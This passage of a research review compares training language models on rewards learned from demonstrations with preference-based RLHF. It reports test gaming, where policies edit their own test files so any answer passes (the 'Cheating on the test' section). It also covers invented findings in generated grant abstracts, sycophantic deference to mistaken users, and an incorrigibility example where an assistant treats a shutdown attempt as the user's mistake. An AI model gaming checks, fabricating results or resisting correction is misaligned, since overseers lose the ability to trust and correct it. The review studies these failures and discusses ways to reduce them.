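DeepMath may be an easier test of the discriminator than it looks, because each problem has one correct answer and RARO's discriminator receives it alongside the policy's answer. The discriminator could do most of what a verifier does by checking whether the two match and declaring a tie if they do. Many Countdown puzzles have several solutions, so checking for a match isn't enough there. Poetry has no correct answer, so it is the closest of the three to the tasks RARO is meant for. On poetry, RARO's win rate was more than four times SFT's, but the policy still lost three quarters of the comparisons, and its reward oscillated during training.

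Cai and colleagues also used the discriminator after training, to compare the policy's drafts in a knockout tournament. With 16 drafts per problem, this raised the larger model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps.

### The discriminator's probability as the only reward

Bou and colleagues went back to judging one answer at a time. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), trains the discriminator as a separate model, so it can be larger than the policy. The discriminator receives the question and the answer but not the reasoning. It outputs a single letter, A for a demonstration or B for the policy's answer, and the probability it assigns to A is the policy's entire reward. Answers in the wrong format get zero. If the discriminator became too accurate, nearly all of the policy's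 answers would get a reward close to zero, so RAL skips most discriminator updates while the discriminator's recent accuracy is above a threshold.

This worked, while Cai and colleagues' single-answer version was unstable, probably because RAL uses the probability itself as the reward. If two answers each have a 50% chance of being the expert's, both get 0.5, whereas a yes-or-no verdict could give one of them 1 and the other 0. Neither paper compares the two kinds of reward directly.

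Bou and colleagues first tried RAL on tasks for which they had a verifier but used it only for evaluation:

- Multiplying two four-digit numbers, with a policy of 0.6 billion parameters.
- Countdown-Code, a version of the puzzle in which the policy (1.7 billion parameters) writes its expression into a small program and could also edit the file that tests it.
- Working out a molecule's formula from a text notation called SMILES, with a policy of 8 billion parameters. For ethanol, the notation is CCO and the answer is C2H6O, so the model has to add the hydrogen atoms that the notation leaves out.

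| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier and discriminator together | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, discriminator the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger discriminator | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The multiplication and molecule figures are the share of correct answers. The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, which include 0.2 for a readable program that fails the test. An average reward of 0.878 therefore corresponds to a pass rate between 85% and 88%, and SFT's 0.449 to one between 31% and 45%.

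On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL with a larger discriminator matched the verifier to within the margins of error. However, RAL trained for longer than the verifier-based runs, and Bou and colleagues report each run's best score on the evaluation problems, which slightly favours longer runs.

Bou and colleagues tested the SFT models with reasoning switched off because their training data contained none. SFT scored 0.5% on multiplication, which shows how little of it a small model can do without reasoning. On molecular formulas, however, SFT beat every other method by a wide margin. An 8-billion-parameter model can apparently learn to count atoms in a short text without intermediate steps, and when that is possible, SFT takes less compute and gives better results.

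RAL's lead over the verifier on molecular formulas is more surprising, because the verifier gives the true score. The way the training algorithm uses rewards may explain it. The algorithm samples eight answers to each question and shifts probability towards those that score above the group's average. With a verifier, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. If the policy is right 5% of the time, that happens in 66% of groups. A discriminator can still score a formula with one extra hydrogen above one that is wildly wrong. Bou and colleagues observed that many more groups had unequal rewards under RAL than with the verifier.

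### How a discriminator could learn what is correct

A discriminator trained only to recognise demonstrations may rely on superficial cues at first, but Bou and colleagues suggest that competition with the policy removes these cues one after another. When the problem is 4,827 × 3,916, the discriminator could start by rejecting products with the wrong number of digits. Once the policy always gets the length right, the discriminator needs another cue, such as the last digit, which has to be 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. If this continues for long enough, only the correct product will pass.

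The measurements fit this account. Scores from larger discriminators were more strongly related to how close an answer was to the truth. On multiplication, the discriminator's accuracy fell almost to 50% by the end of training, but it still tended to give higher scores to answers with smaller errors.

Larger discriminators also gave better policies. Bou and colleagues tried five sizes on Countdown-Code, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. With discriminators smaller than 14 billion, the policy stopped improving or got worse. With the 14-billion discriminator, the policy came close to the verifier-trained one, and with the 32-billion discriminator it surpassed it after 4,000 training steps. The best discriminator was about 19 times the size of the policy. It adds to the cost of training, though developers can discard it afterward.

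It is less clear how much these discriminators learned from the demonstrations. In their instructions to the discriminator, Bou and colleagues described the multiplication demonstrations as exact products and gave the rules for a valid Countdown-Code solution. A model with 32 billion parameters may well be able to check simple arithmetic before it sees any demonstrations, in which case it would only have to learn that correct answers come from the expert. The instructions for molecular formulas contained only the question, so that task is a better test of what the discriminator learned from the demonstrations.

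### Frozen discriminators

Bou and colleagues tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning by training a policy to write abstracts of research papers. The demonstrations were 5,000 biomedical abstracts, but the policy was prompted only to write a plausible abstract, with no mention of medicine. In one run, the reward came from Claude Haiku 4.5 with its weights frozen. Haiku received the policy's abstract alongside a real one and had to pick the real one. It was also told that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical.

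The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, an ecology topic outside the intended field. With RAL and a 14-billion-parameter discriminator that kept training, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

A discriminator that keeps training can penalise repetition even though it sees only one abstract at a time. Suppose one real abstract in 10,000 is about oysters and microplastics, compared with 98% of the policy's. The formula for the best discriminator then gives an oyster abstract a score of

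$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001+0.98}\approx 0.0001$$

so the policy has to move on to other subjects. A frozen model's opinion of an oyster abstract doesn't change however many of them the policy writes.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Haiku was also a different model from the trained discriminator, compared two abstracts instead of judging one, and gave a reward of 0 or 1 instead of a probability.

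### Grant proposals

The hardest test in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* was writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. The demonstrations were about 20,000 abstracts of funded projects. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the discriminator 235 billion. As in RARO, the discriminator also trained on some of the policy's earlier answers.

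Evaluators saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to say which was generated. The human evaluators all had, or were studying for, a doctorate in a biomedical field. The table shows how often they and a group of five language models chose wrongly:

| Source of the generated abstract | People fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same model before RAL | 44% | 4% at most |
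| SFT on the same demonstrations | not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so people could not reliably tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. The untrained model already fooled people 44% of the time, and RAL's figure has a margin of error of 9 points, so RAL's advantage with people is smaller than it first appears. The language models were much harder to fool, and RAL's lead with them is clear. The commercial models were also at a disadvantage because they had not trained on the funded abstracts.

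Bou and colleagues report that the arguments in later abstracts were more coherent, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings and experiments designed to rule out other explanations. The policy was given only a title, so the findings were invented. Evaluators were asked to identify the generated abstract, not to judge which proposal was better.

### Combining demonstrations with a verifier

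Damani and colleagues also trained a discriminator alongside a language model, but kept the verifier. They added the discriminator because correct answers can be bad in ways a verifier doesn't measure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python programs, using 22,000 fixes by human programmers. When the only reward was for passing the tests, the model learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. People usually change only a few lines, which makes a fix easier to check.

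Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies the two rewards:

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

The first factor is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration, and $\phi(y)$ is the part or description of the answer that the discriminator takes as input. The policy receives no reward for a wrong answer, even one that looks human, and receives more reward for correct answers that resemble the demonstrations than for those that don't.

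The discriminator reward must never be negative, because it is multiplied by a correctness score of 1 or 0. If $D$ is 0.2, the log-ratio $\log D-\log(1-D)$ used in AIRL is −1.39. A correct answer would then receive −1.39 and a wrong one 0, so the policy would be rewarded more for wrong answers. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive but has no upper limit, and a few extreme values can destabilise training. Using $D$ itself as the reward avoids both problems, and RAL does this too.

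In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the verifier alone did, and kept its changes about as small as the human programmers'. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy on the discriminator's reward alone, it learned to make small changes, but its accuracy did not improve. They conclude that style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness, because the size of a change is visible while its correctness is only implicit.

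The choice of $\phi$ mattered most in a test on short stories, where the "verifier" was a language model that chose between the policy's story and a human one. A discriminator that read the full stories relied heavily on length, which made the length of the policy's stories swing up and down. Damani and colleagues instead gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. Training became more stable and the policy won more comparisons. The developer chooses what these descriptions cover, so part of the reward comes from the developer's judgement. In bug fixing, $\phi$ only removed the model's reasoning.

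VARL's stories won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2%. Stories produced by training on the preference judge alone won slightly more often, but over half of them had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories.

### Cheating on the test

In Countdown-Code, the policy can easily cheat by rewriting the test file so that any expression passes. Damani and colleagues used demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, a tenth of which cheated in this way. After SFT on these, they trained the policy on whether its program passed the policy's own version of the test. More than 96% of its answers then cheated. A KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model didn't prevent this at any of the strengths they tried. With VARL, 1% of answers cheated, and the share of puzzles the policy really solved rose from 20% to about 60%, nearly as high as when training used a test that the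 policy couldn't edit.

How the rewards are combined matters. Suppose the discriminator scores an honest solution 0.6, an honest but wrong attempt 0.5, and an edited test 0.05.

| Answer | Passes | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Edits the test | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

If the program adds the rewards, cheating earns about two thirds as much as a solution and twice as much as an honest failure, so a policy that can't yet solve many puzzles will learn to cheat. If it multiplies them, cheating earns almost nothing. Damani and colleagues found that multiplying worked much better than adding on Countdown-Code, but the choice made little difference in bug fixing.

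During VARL's training, cheating rose briefly at around step 30 and then fell back. The formula for the best discriminator explains the fall. If 96% of the policy's passing answers cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, a cheating answer scores $0.1/(0.1+0.96)$, or 0.09, and an honest one scores 0.96. But the same formula predicts that cheating will settle at 10%, where both kinds of answer score 0.5. If only 1% of the policy's passing answers cheated, a cheating answer would score 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, so training would push the policy to cheat more.

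The stored answers may explain why cheating stayed at 1%. VARL's discriminator draws half of the policy answers it trains on from a random sample of all those that have passed so far, including the cheating from around step 30. It would therefore keep treating edited tests as typical of the policy after the policy had stopped editing them. Damani and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they warn that VARL won't always prevent cheating. If most of the demonstrations had contained cheating, the discriminator would have rewarded it.

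### Why the results disagree

Damani and colleagues also ran Countdown-Code with the discriminator's reward alone. The policy seldom cheated, but its accuracy hardly improved. Bou and colleagues trained on the discriminator alone in nearly the same task and matched a verifier. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Damani and colleagues | Bou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, after SFT | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters |
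| Discriminator | 3 billion parameters | 1.7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Training | One pass through 15,000 examples, about 120 steps | Up to 10,000 steps |
| Demonstrations | By o4-mini, a tenth of them cheating | By GPT-5.5, all checked by a program |
| What the discriminator sees | Both complete files | The expression, whether the test file changed, and the rules |

Discriminator size can't be the whole explanation. When Bou and colleagues used a discriminator the same size as the policy, the average reward still reached 0.718, so at least 65% of submissions passed. RARO also succeeded on Countdown with a single small model as both policy and discriminator, although its discriminator could reason and see the expert's answer.

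Training length is a more plausible explanation. RAL overtook the verifier after 4,000 steps, or about 17 passes through the examples, whereas Damani and colleagues trained for 120 steps, or one pass. If a discriminator has to learn superficial cues before it can learn to recognize correctness, 120 steps may have been enough only for the superficial cues. Their bug-fixing run was almost as short, at about 170 steps.

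The cheating demonstrations are a less likely cause. Even if a tenth of the demonstrations cheat, none has to contain an honest but wrong expression, so a good discriminator could still learn to reject wrong expressions. The starting model may have mattered more, since Qwen3 models can already reason at length. But RARO learned to search for solutions even though it started from Qwen2.5, which had not been trained to reason at length.

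Bug fixes may also be inherently harder to check. A model can check a Countdown expression with two or three arithmetic operations, but to check a bug fix it has to work out what a program does on inputs it may not have seen. A wrong fix can also differ from the right one by a single character. Bou and colleagues did not try bug fixing, so their success doesn't contradict that part of Damani and colleagues' findings.

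None of these papers separates the possible causes. Running the discriminator-only version of VARL for several thousand steps, first with the original discriminator and then with a larger one, would show how much training length and discriminator size each contribute. Running RAL on the bug-fixing data would test the effect of the task. It would also help to ask a 32-billion-parameter model, without training it as a discriminator, whether each Countdown-Code answer is correct, and to use its probability of "yes" as the reward. If that worked as well as RAL, the large discriminator's success on this task would be due mainly to the arithmetic ability it already had, and the demonstrations would have added little.

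## How demonstration-trained and preference-trained models differ

A reward learned from preference labels is high for answers that raters approve of, while one learned from demonstrations is high for answers that resemble the demonstrator's. Either can be high for a poor answer, since raters may like flattery and a learner may copy the look of good work without the substance. Most language models have learned from both kinds of data, so it is difficult to trace a fault to one of them.

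### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is surely Sydney. An annotator who believes the same, or who finds contradiction rude, may prefer an answer that agrees. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived what RLHF does with such a preference. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false claim. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over the answers that correct the user. The best policy under RLHF's objective changes the share of agreeing answers by

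$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer has a reward 1 higher, training with $\beta=1$ raises the share of agreeing answers to 54%, and $\beta=0.5$ raises it to 76%. If corrections have the higher reward instead, the share falls to 14% with $\beta=1$. When agreeing answers have the higher reward and $\beta=1$, a model that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7%, because $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of agreeing answers, is tiny when the model is confident of the facts.

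Whether agreeing or correcting answers get the higher average reward depends on the annotators. Shapira and colleagues proved that when the Bradley-Terry formula describes the annotators correctly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. A majority of votes is not enough. If 60% of annotators pick the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% reject it in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of the votes and still gets the lower average reward. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the prompt's writer labels the answers, since the writer is likely to share the prompt's mistake.

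To test how often real reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy comes from the structure of pairwise comparison, so no quantity of labels could remove it. These results count against that view, because reward models trained on the same kind of label favoured correction on most prompts.

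Demonstrations turn out to be an equally good source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of their training, using three benchmarks:

- SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects.
- The Perez benchmark has a user describe their beliefs and then ask which of two opinions the model supports. A score of 50% would be neutral.
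- ELEPHANT looks at personal advice, and counts emotional validation, avoidance of direct guidance, and acceptance of the user's framing.

The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
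| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. On advice, the large increase came before any preference training. OLMo 3's largest later increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% on opinions, came from a final stage of training with a verifier. These mixed results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models tend to score agreement higher on some prompts and lower on others.

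Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training data. In each model, they found a direction in the internal activations that distinguishes agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and they measured how strongly each training text activates it. The preferred answers in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so the labels do select for agreement. But the average SFT example scored about as high as the average preference example in two of the three models, and training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every model were SFT datasets. However, high-scoring texts contain many words like "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may partly reflect cheerfulness.

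Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two habits that a single score can obscure: deferring to a claim in the prompt and dropping a stated answer when the user objects. Across 13 checkpoints from five model families, every base model already showed the first habit, while the second was largely absent from base models and present in every later checkpoint. Yang and colleagues, however, found that base models often gave way on SycEval. The rebuttals in their tests included arguments and citations, which may be harder to resist than a plain objection, and the researchers had to discard many malformed replies from base models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites another study that traced OLMo 2's sensitivity to such cues largely to SFT.

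None of these experiments trained a model on a reward learned from demonstrations. In theory, a discriminator that keeps training should push the model towards agreeing with people as often as the demonstrator does, just as it should push the model towards the demonstrator's rate of cheating in Countdown-Code. Demonstrations therefore help only if the demonstrator is willing to contradict people.

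### Invented findings

A model trained only to resemble demonstrations can invent facts. Bou and colleagues' RAL model wrote grant abstracts from titles alone, so it made up the preliminary findings it reported.

The reward makes invented results almost unavoidable. Suppose 80% of funded abstracts report a preliminary result and 30% of the model's do. The best discriminator then scores an abstract 0.73 if it reports a result and 0.22 if it doesn't. Its only inputs are the title and the abstract, so an invented result scores as high as a real one. An applicant's report is truthful only because the applicant ran an experiment. The demonstration doesn't include that experiment, so the model can copy the sentence without having run one.

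Bou and colleagues propose giving the model real results to write about and showing the discriminator the same results. The discriminator could then learn that genuine abstracts match the results. Preference labels alone don't solve the problem, since a rater who sees only a title and two abstracts can't tell which findings are real either. But a developer can instruct raters to reject any claim that lacks evidence. To teach the same rule through demonstrations, the developer would need abstracts by applicants who had no findings and said so, but those applicants seldom get funded.

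Resemblance also has an advantage, as Damani and colleagues showed in an experiment with short stories. They trained copies of the same fine-tuned model with VARL, with the preference judge alone, and with the discriminator alone. GPT-5.5 then classified 200 stories from each model by 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing.

Stories from the model trained on the judge's preferences won the most comparisons but varied the least, and about 30% of them were overwritten, which was rare with the other methods. Training on the discriminator alone kept variety close to that of the human stories but raised the win rate only slightly. The starting model and prompts were the same, so this is an unusually direct comparison of training for approval with training for resemblance to human writing. The judge was a language model, so training on human raters' preferences might have changed the stories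 differently.

### What to refuse

Demonstration datasets tend to lack examples for prompts that a model should decline. Because GPT-4's content filter blocked some responses, Sun and van der Schaar had demonstrations for only 60% of their harmlessness prompts, compared with 97% of their helpfulness prompts. The missing demonstrations were probably for the most dangerous prompts, where a developer most needs examples.

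A reward model still scores responses to prompts that the demonstrations don't cover, based on what it learned from other prompts. Suppose a demonstrator refuses 1% of ordinary requests and the starting model refuses 5%. The log-ratio gives a refusal a reward of $\log(0.01/0.05)=-1.6$ and a cooperative answer a reward of 0.04. This is sensible for ordinary requests, which the starting model refuses too often. But if the same penalty carries over to a request for help with poisoning someone, helping gets the higher reward. This may be one reason Zeng and colleagues' reward models lost accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench.

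With preference labels, a developer can choose a dangerous prompt, show annotators one answer that helps and one that declines, and record which is better. Learning from demonstrations can do nearly as well once the prompt is in the collection, because the model generates the bad answer. If the model helps with 30% of dangerous requests and the demonstrator with 0.1%, the log-ratio of demonstrator to model probability for helping is −5.7. The remaining gap therefore comes mainly from the choice of prompts. A developer would also want harmless prompts that resemble the dangerous ones, such as a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix, so that the reward model doesn't learn to favour refusing whenever a prompt mentions poison.

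Neither preference labels nor demonstrations cover a failure that no model has yet produced and no annotator has thought of. Once somebody finds an example of the failure, annotators can judge it immediately, while a demonstrator has to write a good answer to the prompt that caused it.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Raters can prefer an answer that none of them could have written, so preference training is limited by how well people can recognise better answers. With demonstration training, the limit depends on how a developer uses the reward learned from demonstrations.

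A fixed reward can push a model past the demonstrator, whereas a discriminator that keeps training doesn't reward the model for going further. Training on a fixed log-ratio between demonstrator and starting model, with a penalty strength below 1, exaggerates whatever distinguished the two, as in the calculation where SPIN overshot the demonstrator's share of "Canberra". Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the starting model is right 20% of the time and the demonstrator 40%. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained model is right 64% of the time. The demonstrator only has to be right more often than the starting model, even if it is usually wrong. The same training also amplifies errors, so if the starting model repeats a misconception 50% of the time and the demonstrator 60%, the trained model repeats it 69% of the time.

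The trained model can thus improve on the demonstrator only if the demonstrator differs from the starting model mostly in ways that matter. A stronger language model may be more accurate but also use more bullet points, and exaggerating these differences increases both. Another source of information can help, such as a verifier or a larger discriminator that can already check arithmetic. In games, D-REX outperformed its demonstrators by assuming that more noise makes play worse, but this assumption gives little guidance about honesty or tact.

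The language-model experiments provide little evidence that models trained on demonstrations surpass their demonstrators. Zeng and colleagues' small summariser and RARO's poetry model both lost most comparisons with their demonstrators. Sun and van der Schaar's GPT-2 outscored GPT-4 on harmlessness, though the measure is doubtful. On helpfulness, where good answers vary more, their fine-tuned model scored below GPT-4. Preference-trained models have done better against their demonstrators, though in the case of OpenAI's summarisers those demonstrators were only Reddit users.

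### Fixed and retrained rewards

A fixed reward that can take a model past its demonstrator can also take it past the point where the reward makes sense. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with preference labels. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they selected the best of more and more drafts, the large model's score, relative to its starting value, roughly followed

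$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$.

Shapira and colleagues' formula shows how a small error can produce such a reversal. Suppose half of a model's answers to a mistaken user are corrections, each with a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% have a reward of 0, but 1% contain some phrase that the reward model badly overrates, with a reward of 6. The average reward for agreement is only 0.06, so the reward model looks sound. After training, the share of agreeing answers is:

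| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Agreeing answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 99.5% |

Training improves the model if the penalty is strong, but if it is weak, the rare overrated answers dominate because the exponential gives a reward of 6 far more weight than a reward of 1. This would happen whether the reward came from labels or from demonstrations. The collapse into abstracts about oysters suggested that a frozen discriminator or judge is as vulnerable to this problem as a frozen preference model.

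Developers can fix both kinds of model by retraining them. Preference-trained models require new labels, which take annotators' time, but for demonstration-trained models developers can reuse the same demonstrations, with the new outputs as negative examples.

A reward that keeps changing brings problems of its own. In RAL's training on grant abstracts, the discriminator's accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered as the model found new ways to fool it. Bou and colleagues smoothed these swings by keeping two copies of the discriminator, one that trained and one that gave the rewards. After each round they moved the second copy part of the way towards the first:

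$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\phi+\tau\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the copy in training, $\bar\phi$ for those of the copy that gives rewards, and $\tau$ for a number between 0 and 1. With $\tau=0.1$, for example, the old weights would still make up 35% of the mixture after ten rounds. Performance continued to fluctuate even so. Damani and colleagues likewise say that they reduced the instability of their method through engineering effort and did not eliminate it.

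A reward that changes during training is also hard to interpret. A policy can improve for weeks while its average score stays near 0.5, because the discriminator improves too. The developer needs an outside measure to tell whether training is working and when to stop. For open-ended tasks, that measure is usually a set of preference judgements.

### Who wrote the demonstrations

Experiments described as free of human preferences often rely on preference judgements indirectly. The table shows where the demonstrations in some of these experiments came from and any judgements that may have shaped them.

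| Demonstrations | Written by | Judgement behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries used by Zeng and colleagues | A model with 6.9 billion parameters | RLHF on human labels |
| UltraChat dialogues, used with SPIN and by Zeng and colleagues | OpenAI's models | OpenAI's post-training |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness answers used by Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-4 | RLHF and a content filter |
| Countdown-Code solutions used with VARL | o4-mini | OpenAI's post-training |
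| Countdown-Code solutions used with RAL | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's post-training and a program's check |
| Bug fixes used with VARL | People | None by raters |
| Short stories used with VARL | Reddit users | Readers' votes |
| Poems used with RARO | Published poets | Selection for publication |
| Grant abstracts used with RAL | Applicants | Reviewers' funding decisions |
| Texts in DITTO's user study | The 16 participants | None |

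The subtitle of Zeng and colleagues' 2025 paper accurately describes the method as alignment without "explicit" human preferences. Their summariser never trained on preference labels, but it learned to imitate a model that had trained on many. A developer with access to such a model can avoid collecting more labels, but the result doesn't show that anyone could have built the imitated model without them.

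Demonstrations by people fit the claim more closely, although several of these collections also involve judgement. Damani and colleagues ranked the Reddit stories by their scores and kept those near the top. Reviewers had chosen the funded proposals over others. Using these existing votes and reviews is cheaper than commissioning labels, but they still contain information about what people prefer. The bug fixes and the participants' own texts are the clearest cases without such information. Models trained on them learned to make small edits and to write like a particular person, respectively. None of the human-written collections in the table was used to train a general assistant.

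Faults can pass from model to model in the same way. Yang and colleagues point out that preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data they examined, so some of the sycophancy they traced to SFT may have come from preference labels. As a first check, they measured a collection of human-written Reddit answers, which activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT data or the preference data did. Settling the question would require training one copy of a base model on human answers and another on a preference-trained model's answers to the same prompts, then comparing the two.

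The choice of demonstrators also determines whose habits the model learns. A model trained on highly rated Reddit stories learns the taste of people who vote on Reddit, just as a reward model learns the taste of the annotators the developer hired. The developer knows who those annotators were and what instructions they received. When GPT-4 writes the demonstrations, another company holds the equivalent information about the people who shaped GPT-4's behavior, and most of it isn't public.

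### Accepting correction

Some researchers value reward learning for a reason that has little to do with quality. They hope that a system which is unsure what people want will let people correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) made this argument precise in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is $u$. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows $u$ and stops the action exactly when it is harmful, proposing is worth

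$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0)$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better option, acting or switching off, so the machine always does at least as well by letting the person control the off switch.

Suppose an assistant has drafted an email to the professor and thinks there is a 70% chance that sending it is worth 2 to the student and a 30% chance that it is worth −3. Sending it at once is worth 0.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking the student first is worth 1.4, because the student will stop a bad email. If the student makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, asking is still worth 0.94. Sending the email without asking is better only if the student's error rate is above about 39%.

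This argument depends entirely on the assistant's uncertainty. If the assistant is sure the email is worth 2, it gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and does worse by asking a fallible one.

Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the uncertainty has to be of the right kind. His examples include a machine whose set of possible reward functions contains an error. Suppose the draft email mentions an invented hospital stay, and every reward function the assistant considers depends on speed and politeness, but none on honesty. The assistant may be unsure whether sending the email is worth 1 or 3, but it assigns zero probability to the email being harmful. By Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise that probability above zero, so when the student tries to stop it, the assistant can only conclude that the student has made a mistake. Carey argued that a system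 should obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of it works, even if the designers got some of the possible rewards wrong.

Both arguments apply whether the evidence about $u$ comes from demonstrations or labels. Either kind of evidence leaves some questions about the reward open, and a method can keep that uncertainty or discard it. Bayesian IRL keeps it as a distribution over reward functions. SPIN, RARO, RAL, VARL and Zeng and colleagues' method each train one reward and then maximise it, as ordinary RLHF does. A discriminator's output of 0.5 expresses uncertainty about who wrote the answer, not about whether the answer would do harm. These methods also train the model to produce an answer, without the option of waiting for a person's decision unless the demonstrations include that option.

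A developer could preserve some uncertainty by training several reward models on the same data and having the system ask whenever they disagree. Carey's objection would still apply, because models trained on the same data may all overlook the same thing.

In the off-switch game, a machine has more reason to defer the less sure it is. Language models often defer when people correct them, but apparently for other reasons. Yao and colleagues found that when a user's objection names an alternative answer, most models after SFT or preference training give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This is closer to a habit of agreeing than to a response to uncertainty, and it leads models to defer to mistaken users as readily as to correct ones.

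### What developers use

Published training recipes still use demonstrations and labels for different stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters. Training starts with SFT on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. Six stages of reinforcement learning follow, for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools, with rewards mostly from verifiers and tests. The last stage is RLHF. The paper describes none of the eight stages as learning a reward from the demonstrations.

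Chang and colleagues treat SFT as a stage that builds abilities, not a warm-up. After SFT alone, their model scored 90.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 84.2% for the official chat version of the same base model, but it scored lower on graduate-level science questions (68.2% against 73.9%). They start with the rewards that are hardest to exploit, so that training spends less time on the others. The preference reward comes last because they think it carries the most serious risk.

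RLHF, the last stage, had a limited but visible effect. It raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on a set of difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. A reward learned from demonstrations would have to improve this kind of open-ended quality to replace preference labels.

Even here, people contributed less than the stage names suggest. The team commissioned no new human annotation. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS wrote many of the SFT answers, and an automated judge supplied the reward in the RLHF stage. The SFT data has six categories: chat, science, mathematics, code and two kinds of agent data. None is specifically for refusals, though the chat data may contain some.

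The models that Yang and colleagues studied also went through SFT before preference training, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 add a final stage with a verifier. These recipes are all open, but the companies behind the most capable models don't publish theirs in comparable detail, so some of those companies may already be learning rewards from demonstrations.

### Equal data and equal cost

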